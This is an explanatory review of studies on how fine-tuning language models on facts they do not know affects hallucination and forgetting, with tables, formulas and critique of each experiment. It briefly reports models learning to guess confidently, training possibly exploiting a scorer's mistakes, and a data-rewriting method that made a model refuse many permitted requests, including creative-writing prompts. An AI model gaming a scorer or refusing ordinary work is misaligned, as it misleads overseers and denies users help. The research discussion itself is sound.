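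John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke's interview with him for UC Berkeley. The technology news site The Decoder reports that he pictured a pretrained model as a store of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a procedure that reads from the store. Training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars teaches it to output what the store contains. Training it to answer "Solo" when asked for the title of the Han Solo spin-off does the same if the film is in the store. If it isn't, the model learns to answer without a stored fact, even though "Solo" is correct. The people who write the examples can't tell which case applies, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model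 on ChatGPT's output, since ChatGPT has facts that the small model lacks.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gave a longer version of the argument and distinguished two things that can happen when a model is trained on an answer it does not know. It may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may learn to make up answers to other questions too. The conjecture is about this second case, so an experiment has to test it on questions the model did not train on. Goldberg concluded that SFT alone can't produce a truthful model and that reinforcement learning has to follow, because invented answers are usually wrong and would earn low scores.

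In the comments under his post, one reader objected that Schulman's picture assumes fine-tuning leaves the store of facts unchanged. If training updates all the weights, it could add "Solo" to the store, as pretraining would have done, and nobody claims that pretraining on true sentences teaches a model to lie. Another reader cited a chart in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models after SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models after RLHF. The chart covers tasks such as summarisation, so it measures faithfulness to a supplied text and is only weak evidence about facts recalled from the weights. Neither side could cite an experiment that varied the share of unknown facts and held everything else constant.

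### Sorting facts by how well the base model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment on the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, the middle of five model sizes. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from Wikidata entries, such as "Where was [person] born?" They picked 12 of its relations at random for training and testing, dropped questions with more than one right answer, and kept every subject and answer in the training set out of the test set. A model could therefore answer a test question only from what it had learned in pretraining.

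Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the base model knew each fact. For every question they built ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples about the same relation. With each prompt they collected one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per fact to sort the facts into four grades.

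| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Facts in the training pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 19,528 |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 13,825 |
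| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 27,673 |

The grades vary a lot by relation. PaLM 2-S always gave the right capital for 4,160 of 6,815 places, but the right record label for only 206 of 7,324 musicians.

Exact matching will have put some known facts in the Unknown grade. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the match and found that 90 were wrong. Testing after fine-tuning gave a stronger check. None of the models trained on the different grades answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, and they should have answered more if many of those facts had been in the weights. Grading with fewer than ten prompts put more known facts in the Unknown grade.

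The researchers considered using invented facts, which are certain to be new to the model, but decided against it for two reasons. A false birthplace for a real person may contradict something the model has learned. Facts about an imaginary person are unlike most new facts, which concern people who already appear in the model's training data.

The grades are noisy. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, applied the same procedure to Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, and some facts changed grade when they tested the same model twice with no training in between.

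### What happened as the unknown share rose

Every fine-tuning set had 6,142 examples with the same mix of relations. Gekhman and colleagues varied only the percentage of Unknown facts and filled the rest with facts from the three known grades. They updated all the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on a separate development set. Early stopping means keeping the model from the epoch when that accuracy peaked, which was between the fifth and the tenth.

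Accuracy on the test questions fell as the Unknown share rose, at every length of training, and fell most in the longest runs, by up to 14 points. But because the dataset size was fixed, each added Unknown example replaced a known one, so the fall could have come from losing useful examples. The researchers checked this by deleting the Unknown examples from each set and training on the rest. A set with 25% Unknown facts, for instance, shrank to about 4,600 examples.

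With early stopping, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference, so they had been neither useful nor harmful. After 50 epochs, models trained with the Unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Training for 50 epochs on known facts alone did very little damage.

The timing follows from how fast the model learned each kind of fact. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Development accuracy then declined over the following epochs as the model gradually learned the rest. Unknown facts in the training data do little harm until the model learns to produce them. This also partly answers the objection about updating all the weights. Full fine-tuning did eventually add the new facts, but the model got worse at recalling old ones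 as it learned them.

Developers train assistants for only a few epochs, far fewer than the fifty used in this experiment on a few thousand short questions. The early-stopped result, in which unknown facts did no measurable harm, is therefore probably the better guide to normal SFT. But Gekhman and colleagues caution that a real instruction dataset mixes many tasks, and the best stopping point for one may be far too late for another. They report that Llama 3's developers took the more cautious course of keeping their instruction examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

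### The fitted relation

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs with a linear regression. They recorded test accuracy after every epoch of every run, and predicted it from the number of examples the model had learned by then:

Accuracy = β₀ + β_kn × (N_kn / |D|) + β_unk × (N_unk / |D|)

Here |D| is the size of the fine-tuning set, 6,142. N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model answers correctly at a given point in training, so both start low and rise. The fitted values are β₀ = 36.9, β_kn = 7.3 and β_unk = −8.3, in percentage points. The regression accounts for 86% of the variance in accuracy.

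Take a set with 3,071 known and 3,071 Unknown facts, and suppose that after a few epochs the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the Unknown ones. Those are 45% and 5% of the whole set, so the predicted accuracy is

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8

By the end of training the model has learned everything, and the prediction becomes

36.9 + 7.3 × 0.50 − 8.3 × 0.50 = 36.4

Learning the last known facts added 0.4 points, and learning the remaining Unknown facts took away 3.7.

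The measured accuracies for this half-and-half set were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula gets the size of the fall about right, but its prediction for the end of training is 2.4 points too low. For a set made up entirely of Unknown facts, the formula gives 28.6%, which is 2.8 points above the measured 25.8%. The paper's abstract describes the increase in hallucination as linear. These two cases suggest that the harm may accelerate as the Unknown share grows, but they are not enough to establish a curve.

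The constant 36.9 is the accuracy the line predicts for a fine-tuned model that has learned none of its training examples, not the accuracy of the base model. The paper does not report the base model's overall accuracy on the test questions, but the grades allow an estimate of its range. With greedy decoding, the base model gets all of the HighlyKnown facts right, which are 23.5% of the test set. It gets between one and nine in ten right on the MaybeKnown facts, which are 25.8% of the set, and none of the others. Its greedy accuracy is therefore between about 26% and 47%, a range that contains nearly every fine-tuned result in the paper. So the overall scores can be used to compare ways of fine-tuning, but they don't show whether fine-tuning itself raised or lowered recall.

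The effect also appeared on kinds of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven relations they had held out, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. The coefficients were smaller, 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for Unknown ones, but had the same signs, and accuracy fell by up to 6 points. Goldberg's harmless case, in which the model only memorises the new pair, can't explain why learning the locations of obscure towns made the model slightly worse at naming founders.

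### Which facts to train on

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one grade at a time, again with 6,142 examples, and on a set that kept the natural mix of grades. The table gives test accuracy in percent, first with early stopping and then after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
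| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The HighlyKnown column does allow a comparison with the base model, which answered all of these questions correctly under ten prompts. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, the model got 44% of them wrong, or about 1,090 of 2,464. With early stopping the loss was only 4.4%. Even after training on HighlyKnown facts the loss was 1.3%, and some of that must be due to luck in the original grading.

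Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, which hardly declined with long training. Fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts, the ones the model knows best, came second. The difference came entirely from questions about less certain facts. At their best point, both models answered over 98% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, but the one trained on MaybeKnown facts also answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown questions correctly, against 60.1% for the other. A likely reason is that the base model gives both right and wrong answers to a MaybeKnown question, so training on it teaches the model to favour the right one, whereas a HighlyKnown example leaves little to correct. The natural mix did equally well with early stopping, so a developer who stops training early may not need to sort the data.

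Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B only on MaybeKnown facts, using a method that trains a small set of added weights, and then graded all the facts again. About 31% of Qwen's WeaklyKnown facts and 43% of Llama's moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none of them had been in the training data. Of the facts that had been HighlyKnown, 21% dropped to a lower grade in Qwen and 14% in Llama. Random changes between tests account for part of the movement in both directions. A fact also loses the HighlyKnown grade if the model fails just one of ten prompts, which makes these losses look larger than the 1.6% that Gekhman and colleagues measured with a single prompt. Still, fine-tuning evidently makes some untrained facts easier to produce and others harder, and overall accuracy shows only the net change.

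### Lost answers and invented ones

Gekhman and colleagues call a fine-tuned model's wrong answer a "hallucination" if the base model could answer the question correctly. In the main experiments, their models never declined to answer, so they gave a false answer to every question they could no longer answer correctly. When the models were fine-tuned on Unknown facts alone, the error rate rose from 62.5% with early stopping to 74.2% after 50 epochs.

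The experiment measured a growing failure to produce facts that the model used to know. Schulman and Goldberg had predicted something different, that a model would start inventing answers where it had no knowledge. The experiment could not have shown PaLM 2-S becoming more willing to answer, because the model was answering everything from the start. Before fine-tuning, it already gave wrong answers to Unknown questions when the prompt held four examples that all ended in an answer.

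Two explanations fit that failure. The model may have learned to respond without drawing on its knowledge, in which case the old facts are still in the weights. Or the weight changes that stored the new facts may have damaged the old ones. Gekhman and colleagues say in an appendix that they treat the two together, but they lean towards the first because the effect spread to relations outside the training data. That evidence is not decisive, since damage to shared weights could also spread. Their last experiment offers a little more support for the first explanation. When they replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know", attempted accuracy no longer fell with long training. However, that change also removed the new facts from the data, so storing them could not have damaged the old ones. A replication in 2026 investigated the cause.

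The study used one model and one style of question. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately left out other kinds of instruction data because such data could have introduced new facts they couldn't count.

### How unfamiliar examples set the default answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the questions on which the base model does badly, and asked what a fine-tuned model gives as an answer to them. Their explanation starts from what training can achieve on an unfamiliar example. The model has no stored association that leads from the question to the answer, so it struggles to learn the right response. It can still lower its average loss by learning one response pattern that suits unfamiliar examples as a group. They define this "blind guess" as

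P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target response or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. The distribution P(y) does not depend on the question. In SFT, the distribution that minimises the loss is simply the frequency of each response among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them end in "B" and half in "C", the best blind guess is B half the time and C the other half. Kang and colleagues hypothesised that a fine-tuned model falls back on this distribution whenever it meets an unfamiliar question.

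They tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 samples. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the negative log-likelihood of the correct letter was above 0.36, which means that the base model gave that letter a probability below about 70%. Both limits are much looser than the one for Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown grade. A fact that a base model gets right four times in ten is unfamiliar here, but Gekhman and colleagues would grade it MaybeKnown.

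The cleanest experiment used MMLU and compared models fine-tuned on two training sets. In the first set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, they were spread evenly only for familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models put most probability on the correct letter when a test question was familiar. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, even when the answer was A or D. Nothing about those questions points to B or C, so the preference must have come from the unfamiliar training examples.

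Kang and colleagues trained three models on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the true answer to every question. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and for the third, they replaced the same number of answers chosen at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model gave more and more wrong answers, while the second increasingly answered "I don't know". The third gave that response at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Since the second and third models were trained on equally many "I don't know" responses, the difference between them came from which questions were paired with that response. The second model must also have some internal signal of familiarity, because otherwise it could not have applied the response selectively to new questions.

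These results change the conjecture. SFT on unknown facts teaches the model what kind of response to give to unfamiliar questions, and that response need not be an invention. In an ordinary dataset the responses to unfamiliar questions are specific and confident, so the model's default response will be too. It is less clear whether this makes errors more common than in the base model, because Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, and the prompted base model also answered the unfamiliar questions wrongly, by definition.

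In the 2024 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues relate the fallback to earlier findings on neural networks without pretraining, whose predictions tend towards a constant when an input is unlike their training data. In those networks, the constant reflects the whole training set. A pretrained model can already handle the familiar part of its fine-tuning data, so the unfamiliar part shapes the fallback.

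### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

A model trained by reinforcement learning has no target responses to copy, so the blind guess becomes whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues again trained two versions that differed in one number. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A guess that is right with probability q earns on average

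2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

If declining to answer is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. With no penalty for declining, a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being right, q, is above 0.6. A random pick among four letters has q = 0.25 and an expected score of −1.75.

On unfamiliar questions in both MMLU and TriviaQA, models penalised during training for declining to answer guessed more and declined less than models trained without that penalty. Both mostly answered familiar questions correctly. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern as Llama 2 in the TriviaQA experiments with SFT and reinforcement learning.

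Goldberg argued that reinforcement learning would discourage made-up answers because they score badly. This holds only if declining to answer scores better, and the simplest rewards give both the same score. He also pointed out that a model that never declines can't be rewarded for declining. Kang and colleagues avoided that problem by first using supervised fine-tuning to make the model decline 40% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% of the time on MMLU.

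### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

The reward model that scores long answers during reinforcement learning is also a fine-tuned language model, so it should have a default output for unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct (1) or false (0). Half of the familiar training examples were correct answers. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the scores drifted towards 1 as test questions became less familiar, even for false answers. When they were all false answers, the scores drifted towards 0, even for correct ones.

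If the reward model underestimates the chance that a claim is true, responses may lose some detail, but overestimating it leads to false statements. Suppose the reward is again +2 for each true claim in a response and −3 for each false one. A claim with a 30% chance of being true earns −1.5 on average, so the language model should leave it out. If the reward model puts that chance at 80%, the claim appears to earn +1 on average, and training encourages the language model to include it.

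Kang and colleagues proposed a way to build a "conservative" reward model, one that errs toward low rewards. They sampled long responses from Llama 2 7B, the base model for the reward model itself, and labelled the claims in them with FActScore. Llama 2's responses on topics it doesn't know are mostly false, so the unfamiliar training examples have low rewards. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts, using 10,000 labelled examples for each model. GPT-3.5 knows more, so its true statements about obscure people earn high rewards that a reward model based on Llama 2 cannot verify. Schulman's "Solo" example illustrates the same problem, with an answer in place of a reward.

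The language models wrote short biographies and plot summaries of books and films. All of them started with SFT on the first sentence of the relevant Wikipedia article, and two then had reinforcement learning, one with each reward model. The standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar topics, unlike the conservative one. The language model trained with conservative rewards made fewer false claims than the SFT model at every level of familiarity, and at least as many true ones. The language model trained with standard rewards made about as many true claims as the one trained with conservative rewards, but considerably more false ones.

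In one sample output, the SFT model was asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends* and described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets. It had learned to give less detail on topics it did not know well.

The gain over SFT is probably somewhat overstated, because FActScore supplied the labels for the reward models and also scored the final answers, so training could have exploited its mistakes. Both reward models had this advantage, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But they differ in their training text as well as in the rewards attached to unfamiliar claims. The conservative one was trained on text from Llama 2 and the standard one on text from GPT-3.5, and both then scored text from a model derived from Llama 2. Some of the conservative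 model's better performance may come from that closer match. A run with GPT-3.5's responses and artificially low rewards for the unfamiliar ones would have separated the effect of the training text from the effect of the rewards.

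## Why new facts disturb old ones, and whether ordinary instruction data does it

Gekhman and colleagues left open whether a model loses old facts in fine-tuning because it learns to answer without drawing on its knowledge, or because storing new facts damages the old ones. The difference matters for post-training because any example with an unfamiliar answer could teach the model to answer this way, while damage should occur only when the model stores new facts, and it may store very few from ordinary instruction data.

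### How a network stores and looks up a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The wording varied, but the name always came before the attribute, so the researchers could measure knowledge by how well the network predicted the attribute in a sentence it had never seen.

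Earlier work describes how larger models recall facts about people. An early attention layer gathers the tokens of a name into one internal representation. The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, use that representation as a key to retrieve stored information about the person. A later attention layer then picks out the attribute the sentence calls for.

The networks learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone, while the attention circuits for recall formed. After the plateau, the networks learned which individuals had which attributes, and at the same time began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

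Overconfidence raises a model's average loss. Suppose four universities are equally common and a model has no information about a person. Its average loss is lowest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when it gives each university a probability of 25%. If it puts 97% on one university and 1% on each of the others, it still has only a one-in-four chance of being right, and its average loss rises to 3.46.

The overconfidence appeared before these networks had gone through any SFT, so it can come from pretraining alone, and a base model may bring it into post-training. The networks had only 44 million parameters outside their word embeddings, so the timing may differ in a large model trained on real text. Zucchet and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the memories in the feed-forward layers, which supports the damage explanation more than the habit explanation.

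### A control with known facts only

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open models, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training. A wrong answer on these means the model no longer produces a fact it used to produce reliably.

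Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. In a control run on the 8,000 known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so neither the format nor the length of training can explain the fall. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, ending at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

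Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, the small model's accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43% when training included the Unknown facts, but only to about 60% when it didn't. The control, which trained on well-known facts alone, did more harm to the weakest knowledge. Its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 4–5%, compared with about 14% for the model trained on the mixture. But WeaklyKnown facts made up just 5% of the questions from which the held-out set was drawn, so the Unknown facts still did far more damage overall.

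### Habit, capacity or overlap

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is behavioural: the model picks up the habit, described by Schulman, of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The second is that a network has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The third is that new facts disturb old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these, they taught the model the countries of many invented places. In one condition, they made the place names by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, the names were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both conditions used the same question wording, countries and training settings, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

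Learning a million facts about name-like places lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points from its peak, while learning a million about codes lowered it by about 4. If limited capacity were the cause, the damage should have been similar, since the model stored the same number of facts in both cases. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the name in the question, not the answer.

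Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code. For all four kinds of name, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's representations and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
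| --- | --- | --- |
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined real name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The graded result is good evidence for overlap. It counts strongly against the simplest behavioural account, in which any unknown answer teaches the model to make things up. It does not rule out a narrower version, in which the model learns to guess only about things that resemble the unknown answers it was trained on. Because a random code looks nothing like a place name, the model could learn to guess about codes and still treat cities as before, whereas training on "Bergadena" might teach it to guess about anything that looks like a city. Kang and colleagues trained models that learned to respond selectively in a similar way.

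Changes inside the network support overlap as the explanation more than this narrower habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of the held-out places moved from their original direction, and found a shift of about 5% when the model learned codes and about 11% when it learned name-like places. A habit of guessing would not necessarily move the representation of a held-out place such as Milan. However, the shift could accompany the forgetting without causing it.

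### A simple model of the interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a textbook model of associative memory. Each subject x has a vector k(x), its key, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix W that sums the products of all stored pairs, and the score of answer y for subject x is

s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new subject x′ with answer a′ changes the score of y for an old subject x by

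Δs(y, x) = η × [u(y) · (u(a′) − ū)] × [k(x′) · k(x)]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the old fact does not change.

Suppose the keys have length 1, and "Italy" leads "Greece" by 0.3 for Milan. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises "Greece" by 0.5 relative to "Italy" for Bergadena. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, the same step raises "Greece" by 0.35 for Milan, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap were 0.1, the change would be 0.05, and the model would still place Milan in Italy. Facts with a small lead are the easiest to lose, which fits the larger fall for MaybeKnown facts.

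For many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues derive an approximate rule, which they describe as qualitative. The chance of forgetting rises with the learning rate and with S, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. The rule gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but it fails when the number of facts changes as well. A million codes with a mean similarity of 0.45 have an S of at least 200,000, while the S of 10,000 recombined names cannot exceed 10,000. The codes should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of 4 points or less, compared with 10.3 for the names. Either the similarity they measured is not the overlap that matters, or the rule leaves something out.

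### When a whole kind of fact is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked whether the damage depends on how the new facts are spread over the training data. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of these people to make them known to the model, and left the others unknown. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on questions about all four attributes, and tested it on known people who did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

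When every fact about one attribute was unknown, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half compared with a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on the other attributes and on real questions from EntityQuestions. Three epochs is a normal length for SFT, so stopping early does not fully prevent the damage. Facts a model has only recently learned from synthetic text may be unusually fragile, but the researchers report the same pattern with real facts throughout.

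They also varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute from 5% to 100%. With the remaining known examples in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated, but removing the known examples made it drop steeply even when only a few unknown ones were left. A small block of entirely new facts may therefore do more harm than the same number mixed with familiar ones. Removing the known examples also takes away practice on that attribute, which could explain some of the difference. A company that adds a few hundred examples about its own products to a large instruction set might create such a block.

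Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention layers and found that, as the share of unknown facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name when it began its answer. Adding a few known facts back to the data late in training restored that attention and much of the lost accuracy. They also concluded that the damage spreads between tasks whose questions share words, even when the meanings differ. But shared wording cannot be enough to cause the damage, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for codes and for name-like places, and the codes did little harm. The wording and the name probably both matter, since recall depends on both.

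### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If storing new facts does the damage, a developer can prevent it by stopping the model from storing them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only some of the weights. Their alternative, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts but penalises it for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The training loss becomes

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

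where L_task is the usual next-token loss, L_distill measures the distance between the output probabilities of the model and of the copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They made the copy after one epoch on known facts, when the model had learned the format but no new facts.

| Training on the mixed set | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
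| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Attention-only training preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. According to an appendix to the paper, updating the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, but the results in the table contradict this. With self-distillation, the model kept most of the old facts and learned most of the new ones. Methods that limit changes to the weights themselves, such as weight decay and low-rank adapters, left held-out accuracy between 80% and 84%.

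### Instruction data with no list of facts

These experiments used thousands of short questions, and the model did not know the answers to at least half of them. Ordinary instruction data, by contrast, has facts scattered through essays, code, advice and jokes. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They tested it on 229 HighlyKnown facts of the kind found in such data.

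Accuracy was 82.1% before training, rose to 86.9% after three epochs, and ended at 79.5%. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the fall of 7.4 points from the peak. The fall from the base model is only 2.6 points, or six questions, which is too few to establish a loss.

The right starting point for measuring the loss is debatable. By the definition of HighlyKnown, the base model had answered all these questions correctly when its prompt contained worked examples, so its 82.1% probably reflects trouble with the question format. The early rise would then be the model learning to answer in the expected form, and the later fall of 17 questions could be real forgetting that the improved format partly hides. Self-distillation and attention-only training ended at 85.2% and 86.0%, which also suggests that ordinary SFT lost something. The fall came between the third and fourth epochs, but an automatic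 judge rated the model's responses highest at the fourth, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by response quality would have chosen one with most of the loss.

### How much of a real dataset is new to the model

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts in an instruction dataset the base model Qwen3-4B-Base already knew. They used 3,468 prompts and responses from the first exchanges of English conversations in OASST1, a collection written by volunteers.

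OpenAI's gpt-5-mini split each response into separate claims and set aside the 38% that needed no stored knowledge, such as opinions. It wrote five questions for each of the remaining 39,853 claims, and the base model answered each question twice. gpt-5-mini then judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

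By this test, the base model had already learned 79.4% of the claims that depend on knowledge, and OLMo 3 7B had learned 80.7%. About a fifth of the facts in an ordinary dataset were therefore new to these fairly small models, a far smaller share than in most of the controlled experiments.

The figure depends on the thresholds, and Becker and colleagues got between 53.6% and 84.7% with other settings. A claim can pass with only two supporting answers out of ten, so some "known" claims have weak support. Some "unknown" claims are also familiar to the base model. For example, seven of its ten answers supported the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, but the claim failed because three questions each produced one answer with a wrong city. About 19% of the rejected claims had no contradicting answers.

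Becker and colleagues then had gpt-5-mini rewrite the responses without the unknown claims, a procedure they call Recall Rewrite. For example, it deleted the correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because the base model answered 27% every time, which is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy. In 302 cases, too little remained to answer the prompt, so gpt-5-mini replaced the response with a refusal.

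### Fewer false claims and many more refusals

The researchers fine-tuned the same base model separately on the original and the rewritten responses, then asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table also includes a version of Recall Rewrite with only 100 refusals in its training data, and UNITcut, an earlier method that removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability.

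| Training responses | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Supported-claim share | FActScore, refusals counted as 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| Recall Rewrite, 100 refusals | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% | 49.7 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims by 20 percentage points, but the model declined to write about half of the people and made half as many true claims. The counts imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000.

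The last column exaggerates the improvement. Unlike Min and colleagues, Becker and colleagues count each refusal as a fully supported answer, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Without the refusals, the averages come to about 34 for the original data and 52 for Recall Rewrite, a gain of 19 points instead of 42. Even that gain may come from the model declining to write about the people it knew least about, rather than from better biographies. Becker and colleagues report that almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

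Much of the improvement on biographies depended on the refusals in the training data. With 100 refusals instead of 302, the share of supported claims was 43.9%, so about three fifths of the gain disappeared. The refusals mattered less on WildHalu, a set of 500 real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share there was 76.6% with the original data, 84.2% with Recall Rewrite and 82.8% when the refusals were reduced to 100.

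UNITcut gives clearer evidence that unknown claims in the training data make a model say more false things. It reduced false claims from about 9,000 to about 6,100, but hardly changed the number of true claims or refusals. The drop therefore cannot be explained by the model refusing to answer about the people it found difficult.

Recall Rewrite had similar effects on OLMo 3 7B. In biographies, the share of claims that were supported rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and the number of true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. The Qwen model's general abilities changed little, though it refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

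### Changing only the known share

The rewritten data differ from the original in length and refusals as well as in the share of known claims. Becker and colleagues therefore built three more training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differ in which knowledge-dependent claims they kept: only known ones in the first, equal numbers of known and unknown ones in the second, and only unknown ones in the third.

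| Known share in training | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Supported-claim share, biographies | Supported-claim share, WildHalu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

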